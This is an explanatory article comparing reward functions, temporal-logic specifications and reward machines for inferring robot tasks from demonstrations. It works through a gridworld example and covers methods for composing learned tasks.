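# Inferring Task Specifications from Demonstrations Instead of Reward Functions

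## Rewards, specifications and learning from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations means working out what a task is by watching someone attempt it. Researchers study it mostly in robotics, where a person can often show a task more easily than describe it. The learner turns records of behaviour into a description of the task, which a planning program can use to choose actions in situations the person never showed.

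The description is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, such as a high number for reaching a charger and a low one for touching lava. An agent that collects as much reward as it can should then do the task. Since 2017, a group at the University of California, Berkeley has developed an alternative called a specification, which is a yes-or-no condition on the whole course of events, such as "reach a charger and never touch lava". The designer of a learner has to choose one of these forms before inference begins, and the choice limits what the learner can find.

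### A gridworld and its parts

A small example from Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a board of square tiles. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The task has three rules:

- Recharge rule: reach a yellow tile.
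- Lava rule: never touch a red tile.
- Drying rule: after stepping on a blue tile, step on a brown tile before going to a yellow one.

A state is a snapshot of one step, here the tile the robot stands on. An action is a choice open to the robot, such as "move north". The dynamics give the probability of each next state for a given state and action, written δ(s, a, s′) = Pr(s′ | s, a). *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the gridworld with an 8 by 8 board, where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32, whatever action it chose. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov condition.

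A policy is a rule for acting. In its simplest form, it gives the probability of each action in each state. The doctoral dissertation *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) uses a broader definition, in which the probabilities may depend on the whole path so far. A robot following the drying rule needs this broader kind of policy, because whether the robot is still wet cannot be determined from the tile it is on.

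An episode is one complete run, and a trace is the full sequence of states and actions in it. A demonstration is a trace produced by the demonstrator, and it may well be a failure. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) opens with a robot that the wind blows off course and that never completes its task. An observer who sees which way the robot was trying to go can still guess that its task was to reach the yellow tile and avoid the red ones. Demonstrations therefore differ from the labelled examples of ordinary machine learning, which someone has already marked as right or wrong.

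A Markovian reward assigns a number r(s) to each state, regardless of what happened earlier. Dynamics together with such a reward make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in this field. The reward of a whole trace is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

R = r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a yellow tile worth 10 contributes about 5.9 if the robot arrives after five steps and about 3.5 if it arrives after ten. Discounting by γ has the same effect on the expected total as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia print the ending probability as γ, which is a slip.)

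### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms instead infer a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). They assume that the expert was roughly optimising some reward. In practice the designer often supplies a list of features, such as "on a red tile" or "distance to the nearest charger", and the algorithm finds a weight for each.

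The case for recovering a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's policy goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*). A policy for the gridworld has to cover every tile, while a reward might need only two numbers, one for yellow and one for red. If someone rearranges the board, the old policy is useless, but a planner may still use the two numbers to find a sensible route. The claim that rewards are transferable needs qualifying, however, because *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator, a reward learned under one set of dynamics or one discount factor carries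 no guarantee under another.

IRL is also ambiguous, as Ng and Russell already recognised, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, and later researchers have proposed other ways to choose among rewards.

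### What a specification is

A specification is a set of acceptable traces. If S is the set of states, A the set of actions and every episode lasts τ steps, a specification φ is a subset of (S × A)^τ, the set of all state-action sequences of that length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also treat φ as a reward, assigned to whole traces rather than individual states, with φ(ξ) = 1 if the trace ξ belongs to the set and φ(ξ) = 0 if it does not. The expected value of this reward is the probability that the agent completes the task.

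People define such a set of traces with a short description, either a formula or a small machine, because there can be too many traces to list. An 8-by-8 board with four actions has 256 state-action pairs, so there are 256²⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of 20 steps, although most are impossible because the robot cannot jump across the board.

The formulas are written in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time. They are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state. For example, "blue" is true whenever the robot stands on a blue tile. The signs ¬, ∧ and ⇒ mean "not", "and" and "if … then". Five temporal operators are enough for the gridworld.

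| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| historically, H a | a has held at every step so far | H ¬red: the robot has never been on lava |
| once, P a | a has held at some step so far | P blue: the robot has been in water |
| since, a S b | b held at some step, and a has held at every step after the last time it did | ¬blue S brown: the robot has dried off and has not been in water since |
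| always, G a | a holds now and at every later step | G ¬red: the robot never touches lava from now on |
| eventually, F a | a holds now or at some later step | F yellow: the robot will reach a charger |

The first three operators refer to the past and the last two to the future. For a finished trace, this difference often doesn't affect the result. For example, checking H ¬red at the last step gives the same answer as checking G ¬red at the first. The past operators are convenient while an episode is still running because their truth at any step depends only on the trace so far.

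### The drying rule as a formula and as an automaton

The recharge rule is P yellow and the lava rule is H ¬red, both checked at the end of the trace. For the drying rule Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a longer formula:

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

The formula means that, at every step so far, if the robot was on a yellow tile and had ever been on a blue one, it had touched a brown tile since it was last on blue.

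Suppose the robot visits blue, then brown, then yellow. At the yellow tile P blue is true, so the formula requires ¬blue S brown, which holds because no blue tile came after the brown one. If the robot goes straight from blue to yellow, the formula fails because there was no brown tile. It also fails on blue, brown, blue, yellow, because the robot got wet again after drying. A robot that never enters water satisfies the rule automatically, even if it stands still on a plain tile for the whole episode. Standing still there also satisfies the lava rule, so only the recharge rule requires the robot to move.

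Two wordings of a rule that would pass for the same instruction in conversation can accept different sets of behaviors. *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a poster by Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues from the same group, says that if the robot enters water, it should eventually go to a drying tile. This rule accepts the sequence blue, yellow, brown, in which the robot recharges while wet and dries off afterwards, but the formula above rejects it. Conversely, a robot that recharges first and then ends its episode in the water breaks the poster's rule but satisfies the formula.

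An automaton, or monitor, does the same job as a formula. It is a finite machine that processes a trace one step at a time, changes its internal state according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects the trace based on its final internal state. The drying rule needs an automaton with three internal states, "dry", "wet" and "failed". It starts in "dry". A blue tile moves it to "wet", and a brown tile moves it back. A yellow tile moves it from "wet" to "failed" but has no effect in "dry". Once in "failed", it stays there. All other tiles change nothing. The automaton accepts any trace that ends in "dry" or "wet".

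Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. Two bits allow four combinations, but three internal states are enough because wetness no longer matters after a failure. The complete task takes five states because the machine must also track whether the robot has recharged yet. "Dry" and "wet" each split into a charged and an uncharged version, and a red tile leads to "failed" from any state. The machine accepts only in the two charged states.

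### Inferring a specification

In their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a demonstration that illustrates the evidence available to a learner. The robot tries to move left, slips into the water, detours to a brown tile and then heads downward, although a more direct route to a yellow tile was available. The detour would waste steps if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, but it makes sense if the task also includes the drying rule.

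To turn this reasoning into a procedure, the learner needs the dynamics M, a collection of demonstrations X, and a concept class, which is the set of candidate specifications among which it chooses. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia add a prior probability for each candidate, expressing how plausible it was before anyone saw the demonstrations. The learner then looks for the specification φ with the largest value of

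Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ)

The first factor is the probability that someone attempting φ would have produced these demonstrations. Calculating it requires a demonstrator model, which is an assumption about how people behave when they attempt a given task. The Berkeley group bases its models on the principle of maximum entropy.

Like rewards, specifications are ambiguous. The set of all traces is a valid specification that every demonstration satisfies, just as every demonstration is optimal under a reward of zero. The opposite extreme is the set containing only the observed demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that, with deterministic dynamics, a reward of 1 for exactly those traces makes only the demonstrations look optimal. Neither specification helps with planning on a new board. The yes-or-no form alone doesn't exclude them, so the demonstrator model, the prior and the choice of concept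 class must.

### Three claims for specifications

Vazquez-Chanlatte and his co-authors claim three advantages for specifications over rewards, each of which is tested in the sections that follow. They put these most concisely in the 2021 paper, where they write that specifications "admit well defined compositions, explicitly encode temporal constraints, and have workspace independent semantics". The workspace is the environment the agent acts in, and "semantics" here means which behaviour counts as acceptable.

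Composition means combining tasks that were learned separately. For two specifications, "do both" is the set of traces that belong to both, and the corresponding reward is the smaller of the two 0/1 values, so an agent earns 1 only by completing both tasks. The natural way to combine ordinary rewards is to add them, but the result then depends on their relative scales. Ho and colleagues describe this problem as the lack of a "common currency".

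History is the simplest of the three to illustrate. A Markovian reward on tiles gives the same reward for a yellow tile whether the robot arrives wet or dry, so it cannot express the drying rule, but the formula and the automaton can. An engineer who already knew the rule could add "is wet" to the state and use an ordinary reward, but a learner does not yet know which facts about the past matter.

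The group's claim about the environment has changed most over the years. In 2017 the group listed the benefits of specifications as temporal dependencies, compositionality and the use of formal methods for planning and verification. It discussed the environment separately, as a problem with rewards, and gave the example of an IRL reward that led an agent into lava after one recharge tile was removed. The introduction to the 2019 paper mentions only composition and history. The point is central to Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation, where he describes a specification as a "dynamics-independent classification of behaviors". He explains that the dynamics still affect which acceptable path is wiser. If the agent might slip, a path along a ledge is riskier than one further back, but both remain acceptable.

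He says this requires people to share a vocabulary for describing what they observe, and that they can still specify the wrong behaviour, which he thinks may be inevitable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia add that "avoid lava" corresponds to a different set of traces when the world changes. By their definition, a stronger wind alone would not change this set, because the set contains sequences and not their probabilities. If the lava moves, the set does change, and although "avoid lava" still applies to the new board, somebody has to tell the learner which tiles are now lava.

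## Does the task depend on what happened earlier?

A reward on tiles is the same whether the agent reaches a charger wet or dry. For the gridworld task, simple arithmetic shows that a designer also cannot produce the right behaviour indirectly, for example by penalising water or rewarding brown tiles.

### Why no choice of tile rewards is enough

Suppose two robots stand on the same plain tile at the same step of their episodes, each with one move left. One has recharged but then fell into the water and is now wet. The other is dry and has not recharged. Each can step onto a yellow tile or another plain tile.

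| History so far | Last move onto yellow | Last move onto plain |
|---|---|---|
| Recharged, then got wet | Fails: recharges while wet | Succeeds |
| Dry, not yet recharged | Succeeds | Fails: never recharges |

Let w and d be the rewards that the wet robot and the dry robot have collected so far, and let y and p be the discounted rewards for a last move onto yellow or plain. A reward that expressed the task would give both successful traces a higher total than both failed ones. The successful traces earn w + p and d + y, and the failed ones earn w + y and d + p. Both pairs add up to w + d + y + p, so no discount factor or choice of rewards can give both successes a higher total than both failures. Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the tile doesn't help, because y and p would still be the same for both robots.

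The drying rule on its own causes a milder problem. Suppose neither robot has recharged, one is wet and the other dry, and each can go to the yellow tile directly or by way of a brown tile. Of the four possible traces, the rule rejects only the one where the wet robot goes directly. A tile reward can rank that trace last if it penalizes water and gives more reward for the brown route than the direct one. But then the dry robot also gets more reward for taking the brown route, so it makes a pointless detour. If the designer gives both routes equal reward to prevent this, the wet robot has no reason to dry off.

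### What Markovian rewards can and cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the general question. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Alice can define her task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set is good enough and every other policy is not.
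- A partial ordering of policies. Some policies are better than others, and Alice may leave some pairs uncompared.
- A partial ordering of traces of a fixed length. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in less than thirty steps, or just get to a subgoal in less than twenty.

A specification is an ordering of traces with only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable.

Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. In the version with traces, the agent acts once in each state. Taking the two actions in either order is good, and repeating either action is bad. Whether the second action is right depends on the first, as in the table above, and the same sum rules out a reward. In the version with policies, any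 reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. Changing the dynamics or the discount factor doesn't fix this. A more familiar task with this problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

Another of their examples is less convincing. It requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. Under that interpretation, nobody could prefer one of these policies to the other, because they produce the same outcomes, so there is no preference for a reward to capture. The objection does not affect the two-action example, where the good and bad policies behave differently in states the agent does reach.

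The drying rule alone matches another case in the same paper, where every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. A Markovian reward can rank that policy below the other three, but it cannot make the other three equally good. Abel and colleagues therefore use two standards: a strict one that requires all acceptable policies to be optimal, and a looser one that only requires them to rank above the unacceptable ones.

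To find out how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. But random sets of policies are not a sample of the tasks people want done, so a robot designer cannot use these figures to estimate how often the problem will come up.

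### Deciding whether a Markovian reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it begins by calculating how often each policy uses each state-action pair, with later uses counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected total reward of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs. Since ρ is known, this sum is linear in the unknown rewards r, and the task can be written as a list of linear conditions. All acceptable policies must have the same total, which must exceed the totals of certain other policies by at least ε. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the algorithm returns those rewards. If not, no Markovian reward expresses the task.

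The algorithm saves work by comparing the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one through a series of single-state improvements. A series that starts with an unacceptable policy has to pass through a neighbour to reach an acceptable one, so if the neighbours are worse than the acceptable policies, all the other unacceptable policies are worse too. The algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as rewards can be any real number. If they must come from a finite list of values, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

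The algorithm takes the task as an input, so it cannot help someone find out what the task is. The policies in Alice's sets also choose an action from the current state alone. If the state is just the tile, the drying rule can be written only as an ordering of traces, not as a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) later proved that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward made of several numbers instead of one can characterise it, but this does not solve the problem because those policies have no memory either.

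Abel and colleagues deliberately left out rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. They also pointed out that allowing such rewards raises the question of whether to redefine the state too, so that the reward becomes Markovian again.

### Adding memory to the state

Changing the state is the usual repair. Recording whether the robot is wet turns the 64 tiles of an 8-by-8 board into 128 states.

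A monitor does this systematically. Suppose the task counts as finished once the robot has recharged while dry. The monitor then needs four internal states: "dry", "wet", "done" and "failed". A combined state is a pair (s, u), where s is the tile and u is the monitor's internal state, so there are 64 × 4 = 256 of them. The five-state monitor described earlier, which keeps track of the robot after its first recharge, would give 320. When the robot acts, it moves to a new tile according to the ordinary dynamics, and the monitor then updates its internal state from the colour of that tile:

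Pr((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = δ(s, a, s′) if the monitor goes from u to u′ on tile s′, and 0 otherwise

A reward of 1 for entering "done" and 0 for everything else is Markovian on these combined states, so any ordinary planning method can use it.

A designer who doesn't know which facts about the past matter could put the entire history into the state, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call unrolling. The agent then receives its reward at the end of the episode, when the state contains the whole trace. With 4 actions and 2 possible outcomes for each, every step multiplies the number of histories by 8. After 10 steps there are 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 histories, or about 1.23 billion states if the shorter histories count as well. After 20 steps there are about 10¹⁸ histories. The monitor still needs only 256 combined states, however long the episode lasts. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid most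 of this growth by storing the histories in a compressed form called a decision diagram.)

### Why inference is harder than design

The monitor is small because it keeps only the distinctions that matter for one task. A learner, unlike a designer, does not yet know which distinctions those are. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia make this their main objection to the usual fix, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that different candidate tasks can depend on different parts of the history.

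For example, suppose a robot visits a blue tile, then a brown one, then a yellow one. At least four rules fit this demonstration, and each needs its own memory:

| Candidate rule | What the learner must remember |
|---|---|
| Dry off after water before recharging | Whether the robot is wet |
| Visit brown before yellow | Whether it has ever been on brown |
| Visit blue before yellow | Whether it has ever been on blue |
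| Step on brown immediately after blue | The previous tile |

A designer could add a flag for each of these and use IRL to infer which ones matter. Every yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags would turn 64 tiles into 65,536 states. A computer can handle that many, but the method only works if the designer thought of the right flag beforehand.

The alternative is to search among possible monitors. A monitor with three internal states that distinguishes five kinds of tile (red, yellow, blue, brown and plain) has a table with 15 entries. Each entry has three possible values, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible tables. With four internal states there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, although many are the same machine with its states renamed. These are too many to check one by one, so researchers have developed algorithms that find the necessary memory while they search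 for the specification.

Whether a task needs memory also depends on what the robot can sense. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) explain that an agent may need memory because it cannot observe everything relevant about the present, or because the task has stages and the agent has to track its progress. The drying rule could fall under either. Wetness is a physical condition, so a robot with a moisture sensor would already have it in the state, and a Markovian reward could express the rule. A task such as "visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order" is different because no sensor pointed at the rooms would show which ones the robot has already visited. Before rejecting a Markovian reward, a designer should check whether the missing fact is something the robot could measure.

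### Reward machines

A reward function can have its own automaton, so the argument about inference counts against fixing the state in advance, not against rewards as such. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name "reward machine". *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account.

A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives out rewards as it changes state. A labelling function determines which atomic propositions are true after each step, such as "on a yellow tile". The machine uses its current state and these propositions to look up its next state and a reward. For the gridworld, with an episode that ends at "done" or "failed", the table could be:

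| Machine state | Tile | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | yellow | done | 1 |
| dry | blue | wet | 0 |
| wet | brown | dry | 0 |
| wet | yellow | failed | 0 |
| dry or wet | red | failed | 0 |

All other tiles leave the state unchanged and give no reward. The combined state space has the same 256 pairs as before, and the reward is Markovian over them.

This machine does the same job as a specification, but a reward machine can also express how much better one outcome is than another. If charging while wet is bad for the robot but still better than a flat battery, the designer can change the fourth reward from 0 to 0.3. In the most general form, each state outputs a reward function instead of a single number, so the agent might lose a little reward for every step before it fetches something and none afterwards.

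Toro Icarte and colleagues state that these machines can represent any Markovian reward with one state and, with more states, any reward that depends on the history only through a finite number of regular expressions, which are the patterns that finite automata can recognise. The machines cannot represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a tile. Episodes of fixed length limit every count, so a large enough machine can represent any specification, provided its propositions distinguish all the states and actions. In the worst case it might need almost as many states as there are histories, but an automaton for the same specification could need just as many.

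The table also helps an agent learn the task, because after each step the agent can work out what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state. A robot that reaches a charger while wet gets no reward, but it can use the same steps to learn how a dry robot should get there. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm still converges to an optimal policy when it uses these imagined experiences alongside the real ones.

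### Learning reward machines from demonstrations

Reward machines would be a weak alternative if someone always had to write the table by hand. Most earlier methods for learning the table needed to observe the rewards or the machine's states, which a demonstrator doesn't supply. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) showed how to learn the table without observing either.

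Shehab and colleagues assume that the demonstrator knows the state of its own machine and chooses actions to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a demonstrator favours better actions without ruling out worse ones, and its action probabilities depend only on the combined state. So if it behaves differently on the same tile after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. They call such a pair of histories a negative example. In the gridworld, a demonstrator would provide one if it usually headed for a charger when dry but for a brown tile after falling into the water.

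The algorithm first searches for a table that separates the two histories in every negative example, starting with one-state machines and adding states until it finds one that works. It searches with a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. It then uses ordinary IRL on the combined states to find the reward numbers.

This gives a practical test of whether a task depends on history. A single negative example rules out every one-state machine, and therefore every Markovian reward on the original states. The test assumes that the demonstrator fits the model and that the two situations differ only in their histories. If one robot has much less time left than the other, that alone might make it behave differently.

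Shehab and colleagues also prove that histories of length |S|·u² are always enough for the learner, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the most states the true machine can have. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side, they and the tile have at most |S|·u² combined positions. A longer history must return to one of these positions, and removing the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combined position. For the gridworld with a four-state machine, the limit is 64 × 16 = 1,024 steps.

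In the experiments, much shorter histories were enough. One task was to patrol four rooms in order on a 4-by-4 grid, where the limit is 256 steps. Histories of 6 steps gave 7,264 negative examples, and the solver found a table in 0.81 seconds. Six tables fitted the examples, all of them the true table with its states renamed. This result relied on knowing that the time spent in each room didn't matter. Without that knowledge, there were 168,341 negative examples and the solver took about 7 seconds.

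Results were less satisfactory on a block-stacking task, in which the robot had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Once the robot had succeeded or failed, it had nothing left to gain and acted at random, so the learner could not use its later behaviour to distinguish success from failure. With four machine states allowed, the learner found more than 1,000 tables that fitted, and with three it found a smaller machine than the true one. A machine that merges success and failure can reproduce the robot's behaviour, but its final state no longer shows whether the robot did the task, as a specification should.

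The method also assumes that the learner knows the probability of every action after every history up to the chosen length. Approximating these probabilities takes many demonstrations. The Berkeley group's approach searches for the most probable specification given the available demonstrations, and does not guarantee that it will recover the task exactly. Researchers could score candidate reward machines in the same way, so the need for so much data comes from the first method and its guarantee, not from reward machines themselves.

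In 2026 the same researchers also dropped the assumption that someone supplies the labelling function. Their newer algorithm starts with only the raw sequence of tiles and has to infer both which tiles belong together and how the machine works. It can discover that certain tiles have the same effect on the task, but not the name people use for them, such as "water".

This makes the search much larger. On the patrol task, histories of 9 steps produced about 414 million negative examples, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore have the learner look for two histories that are equivalent under about half of the remaining candidates and different under the rest, then check whether the expert behaves differently after them. If so, about half of the candidates are ruled out. The learner stored 292,000 negative examples, and in 96.6% of 30 trials it had found the correct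 machine and labels, apart from their names, by a depth of 13 steps. Total running time fell from roughly two hours to one. Shehab and colleagues call the work a "foundational step" and not yet a practical system, since it still requires a small, discrete world and the expert's exact action probabilities.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) use neural networks to learn both the labels and the table from either map coordinates or images. They replace each definite entry in the table with a set of probabilities, so that ordinary neural-network training can adjust it. They then push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 to make the result resemble a finite machine. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with a standard neural-network memory, especially on tasks that included something to avoid. However, the learner receives the true reward at every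 step, which a person demonstrating a task does not provide. The experiments also assumed that the number of symbols was known. The method might offer a way to learn labels from camera images, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning from demonstrations.

### Memory or yes-or-no?

Unlike a Markovian reward, a specification can depend on history and has only two values. These are separate choices, and all four combinations exist.

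| | Numerical | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | Markovian reward | "The robot is on a yellow tile" |
| With memory | Reward machine | Specification |

A reward machine can express the drying rule only because it has memory. A yes-or-no condition on the current tile cannot express it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this with a formal comparison, describing an environment in which both reward machines and linear temporal logic, a common specification logic, can produce a ranking of policies that no Markovian reward can.

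The same paper also finds a ranking that Markovian rewards can produce and linear temporal logic cannot. Suppose three policies are certain to reach a charger, after 5, 10 and 20 steps. A discounted reward for reaching it ranks them by speed. A specification gives each policy either 0 or 1, so it cannot rank all three, whatever deadline it contains.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that a specification cannot express "run as fast as possible", but argue that a different task can often produce the same behaviour. If a runner risks losing at every step, the specification "win the race" is enough to give the runner a reason to hurry. This works when delay carries a risk. On a calm board with no deadline, a robot that only has to recharge eventually has no reason to go straight to the charger.

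In return, the yes-or-no form makes the inference problem simpler. Suppose a learner already has the transition table of a five-state machine that distinguishes five kinds of tile. It may have to find 25 numbers to complete a reward machine, one for each combination of state and tile, and IRL's usual ambiguity applies to all of them. To complete a specification, it only has to choose which of the five states to accept, which it can do in 32 ways. The learner has to find the table in both cases.

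If a designer knows which fact about the past matters, the simplest solution is to add it to the state and use ordinary IRL. Otherwise, the learner has to infer an automaton, and the designer can choose a reward machine if the task has degrees of success or a specification if success and failure are enough. The two have become similar. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines every reward machine as having an accepting state and a rejecting state, so removing the reward values leaves an automaton for a specification.

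## Will the learned task be combined with others?

One person might teach a robot to recharge, another to avoid lava, and a third to dry itself off. Someone then has to combine the three into one task, and how safely they can do so depends on the form in which the robot stored each one.

### Adding two rewards

Suppose one learner has found that reaching a yellow tile is worth 10, and another that touching lava costs c. The designer adds the two rewards together. One route reaches the charger in 3 steps but crosses a lava tile at step 2, and a safe route takes 8 steps. With discount factor γ, the totals are:

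- Short route: 10γ³ − cγ²
- Safe route: 10γ⁸

The robot takes the safe route only if c is greater than 10(γ − γ⁶). That threshold is about 5.8 for a discount factor of 0.7 and about 2.1 for 0.95, so a penalty of 4 works in one case and fails in the other:

| Discount factor | Short route, c = 4 | Safe route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.47 | 0.58 | Crosses the lava |
| 0.95 | 4.96 | 6.63 | Avoids the lava |

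Neither learner is wrong, because penalties of 1 and 1,000 lead to the same best behaviour when avoiding lava is the whole task. Demonstrations of that task alone therefore reveal little about the right size of the penalty. IRL methods that allow for demonstrator errors do infer a size, but it partly reflects how rare those errors were. These methods infer larger rewards from a careful person than from a careless one, even if both were doing the same task.

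A very large penalty for touching lava can stop the robot from recharging when there is wind. On a calm board where the episode ends at the charger, any penalty of 10 or more keeps the robot off the lava if a safe route exists. But suppose the only way to the charger passes a spot where the wind blows the robot onto lava with probability 1/32. With a penalty of 1,000, the average penalty for passing that spot is about 31, which is more than the reward for reaching the charger, so the robot never recharges.

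### Soft-optimal composition

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to combine solved tasks rather than reward functions alone, so that the agent doesn't have to learn each combination from scratch. They usually work with Q-functions, where Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

In the "soft" version, the agent also earns a bonus for randomness, weighted by α, as Shehab and colleagues assume their demonstrators do. Its best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Emanuel Todorov combined rewards in this setting with a soft maximum, log(exp r₁ + exp r₂), which is close to the larger reward when the two are far apart. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that this amounts to "do X or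 Y". They wanted "do X and Y", which they consider more useful for robots, and approximated it by averaging the Q-functions of the separate tasks.

The average is not the true Q-function of the combined task, because each original Q-function is calculated as if all later actions will serve its own task. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where going left earns 10 for the first task and nothing for the second, and going right does the opposite. Without the randomness bonus, the fork is worth 10 under both Q-functions, so their average is 10. But the robot can only go one way, so the most it can earn from the averaged reward is 5.

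Haarnoja and colleagues prove a limit on this error for soft policies:

Q_avg ≥ Q_true ≥ Q_avg − C

C is the total disagreement between the two original policies over future steps, assuming the worst choice of actions. A second bound of the same kind covers the policy that the robot derives from the average. If the two policies mostly agree, the loss is small. If they are deterministic and differ, the measure of disagreement is infinite and the bound is useless, so the method relies on policies with some randomness. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the bound to be quite loose in practice.

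In a simulation, they trained one policy to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to push it to a given vertical position. The merged policies left the cylinder 0.09 to 0.15 units from the combined targets on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained on those targets directly. They also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. In ten attempts each, the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks three times, the avoidance policy never stacked them, and the merged policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. However, the avoidance policy had also been rewarded for moving towards the target block, so much of the movement was already common to both policies.

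Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia object that a bound on lost reward doesn't stop the combined policy from breaking a safety rule. The lava example supports a stronger objection. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a penalty of 4, crossing the lava is the best behaviour for the averaged reward, so even an error-free composition method would send the robot through it. Soft composition saves training time but doesn't solve the problem of scales.

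### A Boolean algebra of tasks

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, give exact rules for "and", "or" and "not", but only for a restricted class of tasks. All the tasks must share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics. Each task ends when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of goals. The tasks may differ only in their rewards at those goals, and each goal's reward takes one of two values, high if the goal is desirable in that task and low if it isn't. There is no discounting, but a small penalty for every step can still encourage the agent to finish quickly.

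When two tasks are combined, "and" takes the smaller of their rewards and "or" takes the larger, while "not" swaps a task's high and low rewards. Averaging the two rewards would give a medium reward to goals that satisfy only one of the tasks, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues show for "go left" and "go down".

Their main example is a building with four rooms and a goal in each. The agent learns two tasks, "reach a top room" and "reach a left room", and can combine them:

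| Goal | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | One but not both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Top right | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bottom left | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bottom right | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in a column, and the agent can carry out any of them without further training.

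Ordinary Q-functions do not hold enough information to combine two tasks into one that requires both. From the bottom right room, the nearest top room is the top right and the nearest left room is the bottom left. The agent's two Q-functions describe how to reach those rooms, but neither describes how to reach the top left, the only room that satisfies both tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn an extended Q-function, which stores a separate value for every goal and imposes a large penalty for ending at a different one. Taking the smaller of the two tasks' values for each goal leaves only the top left room with a high value.

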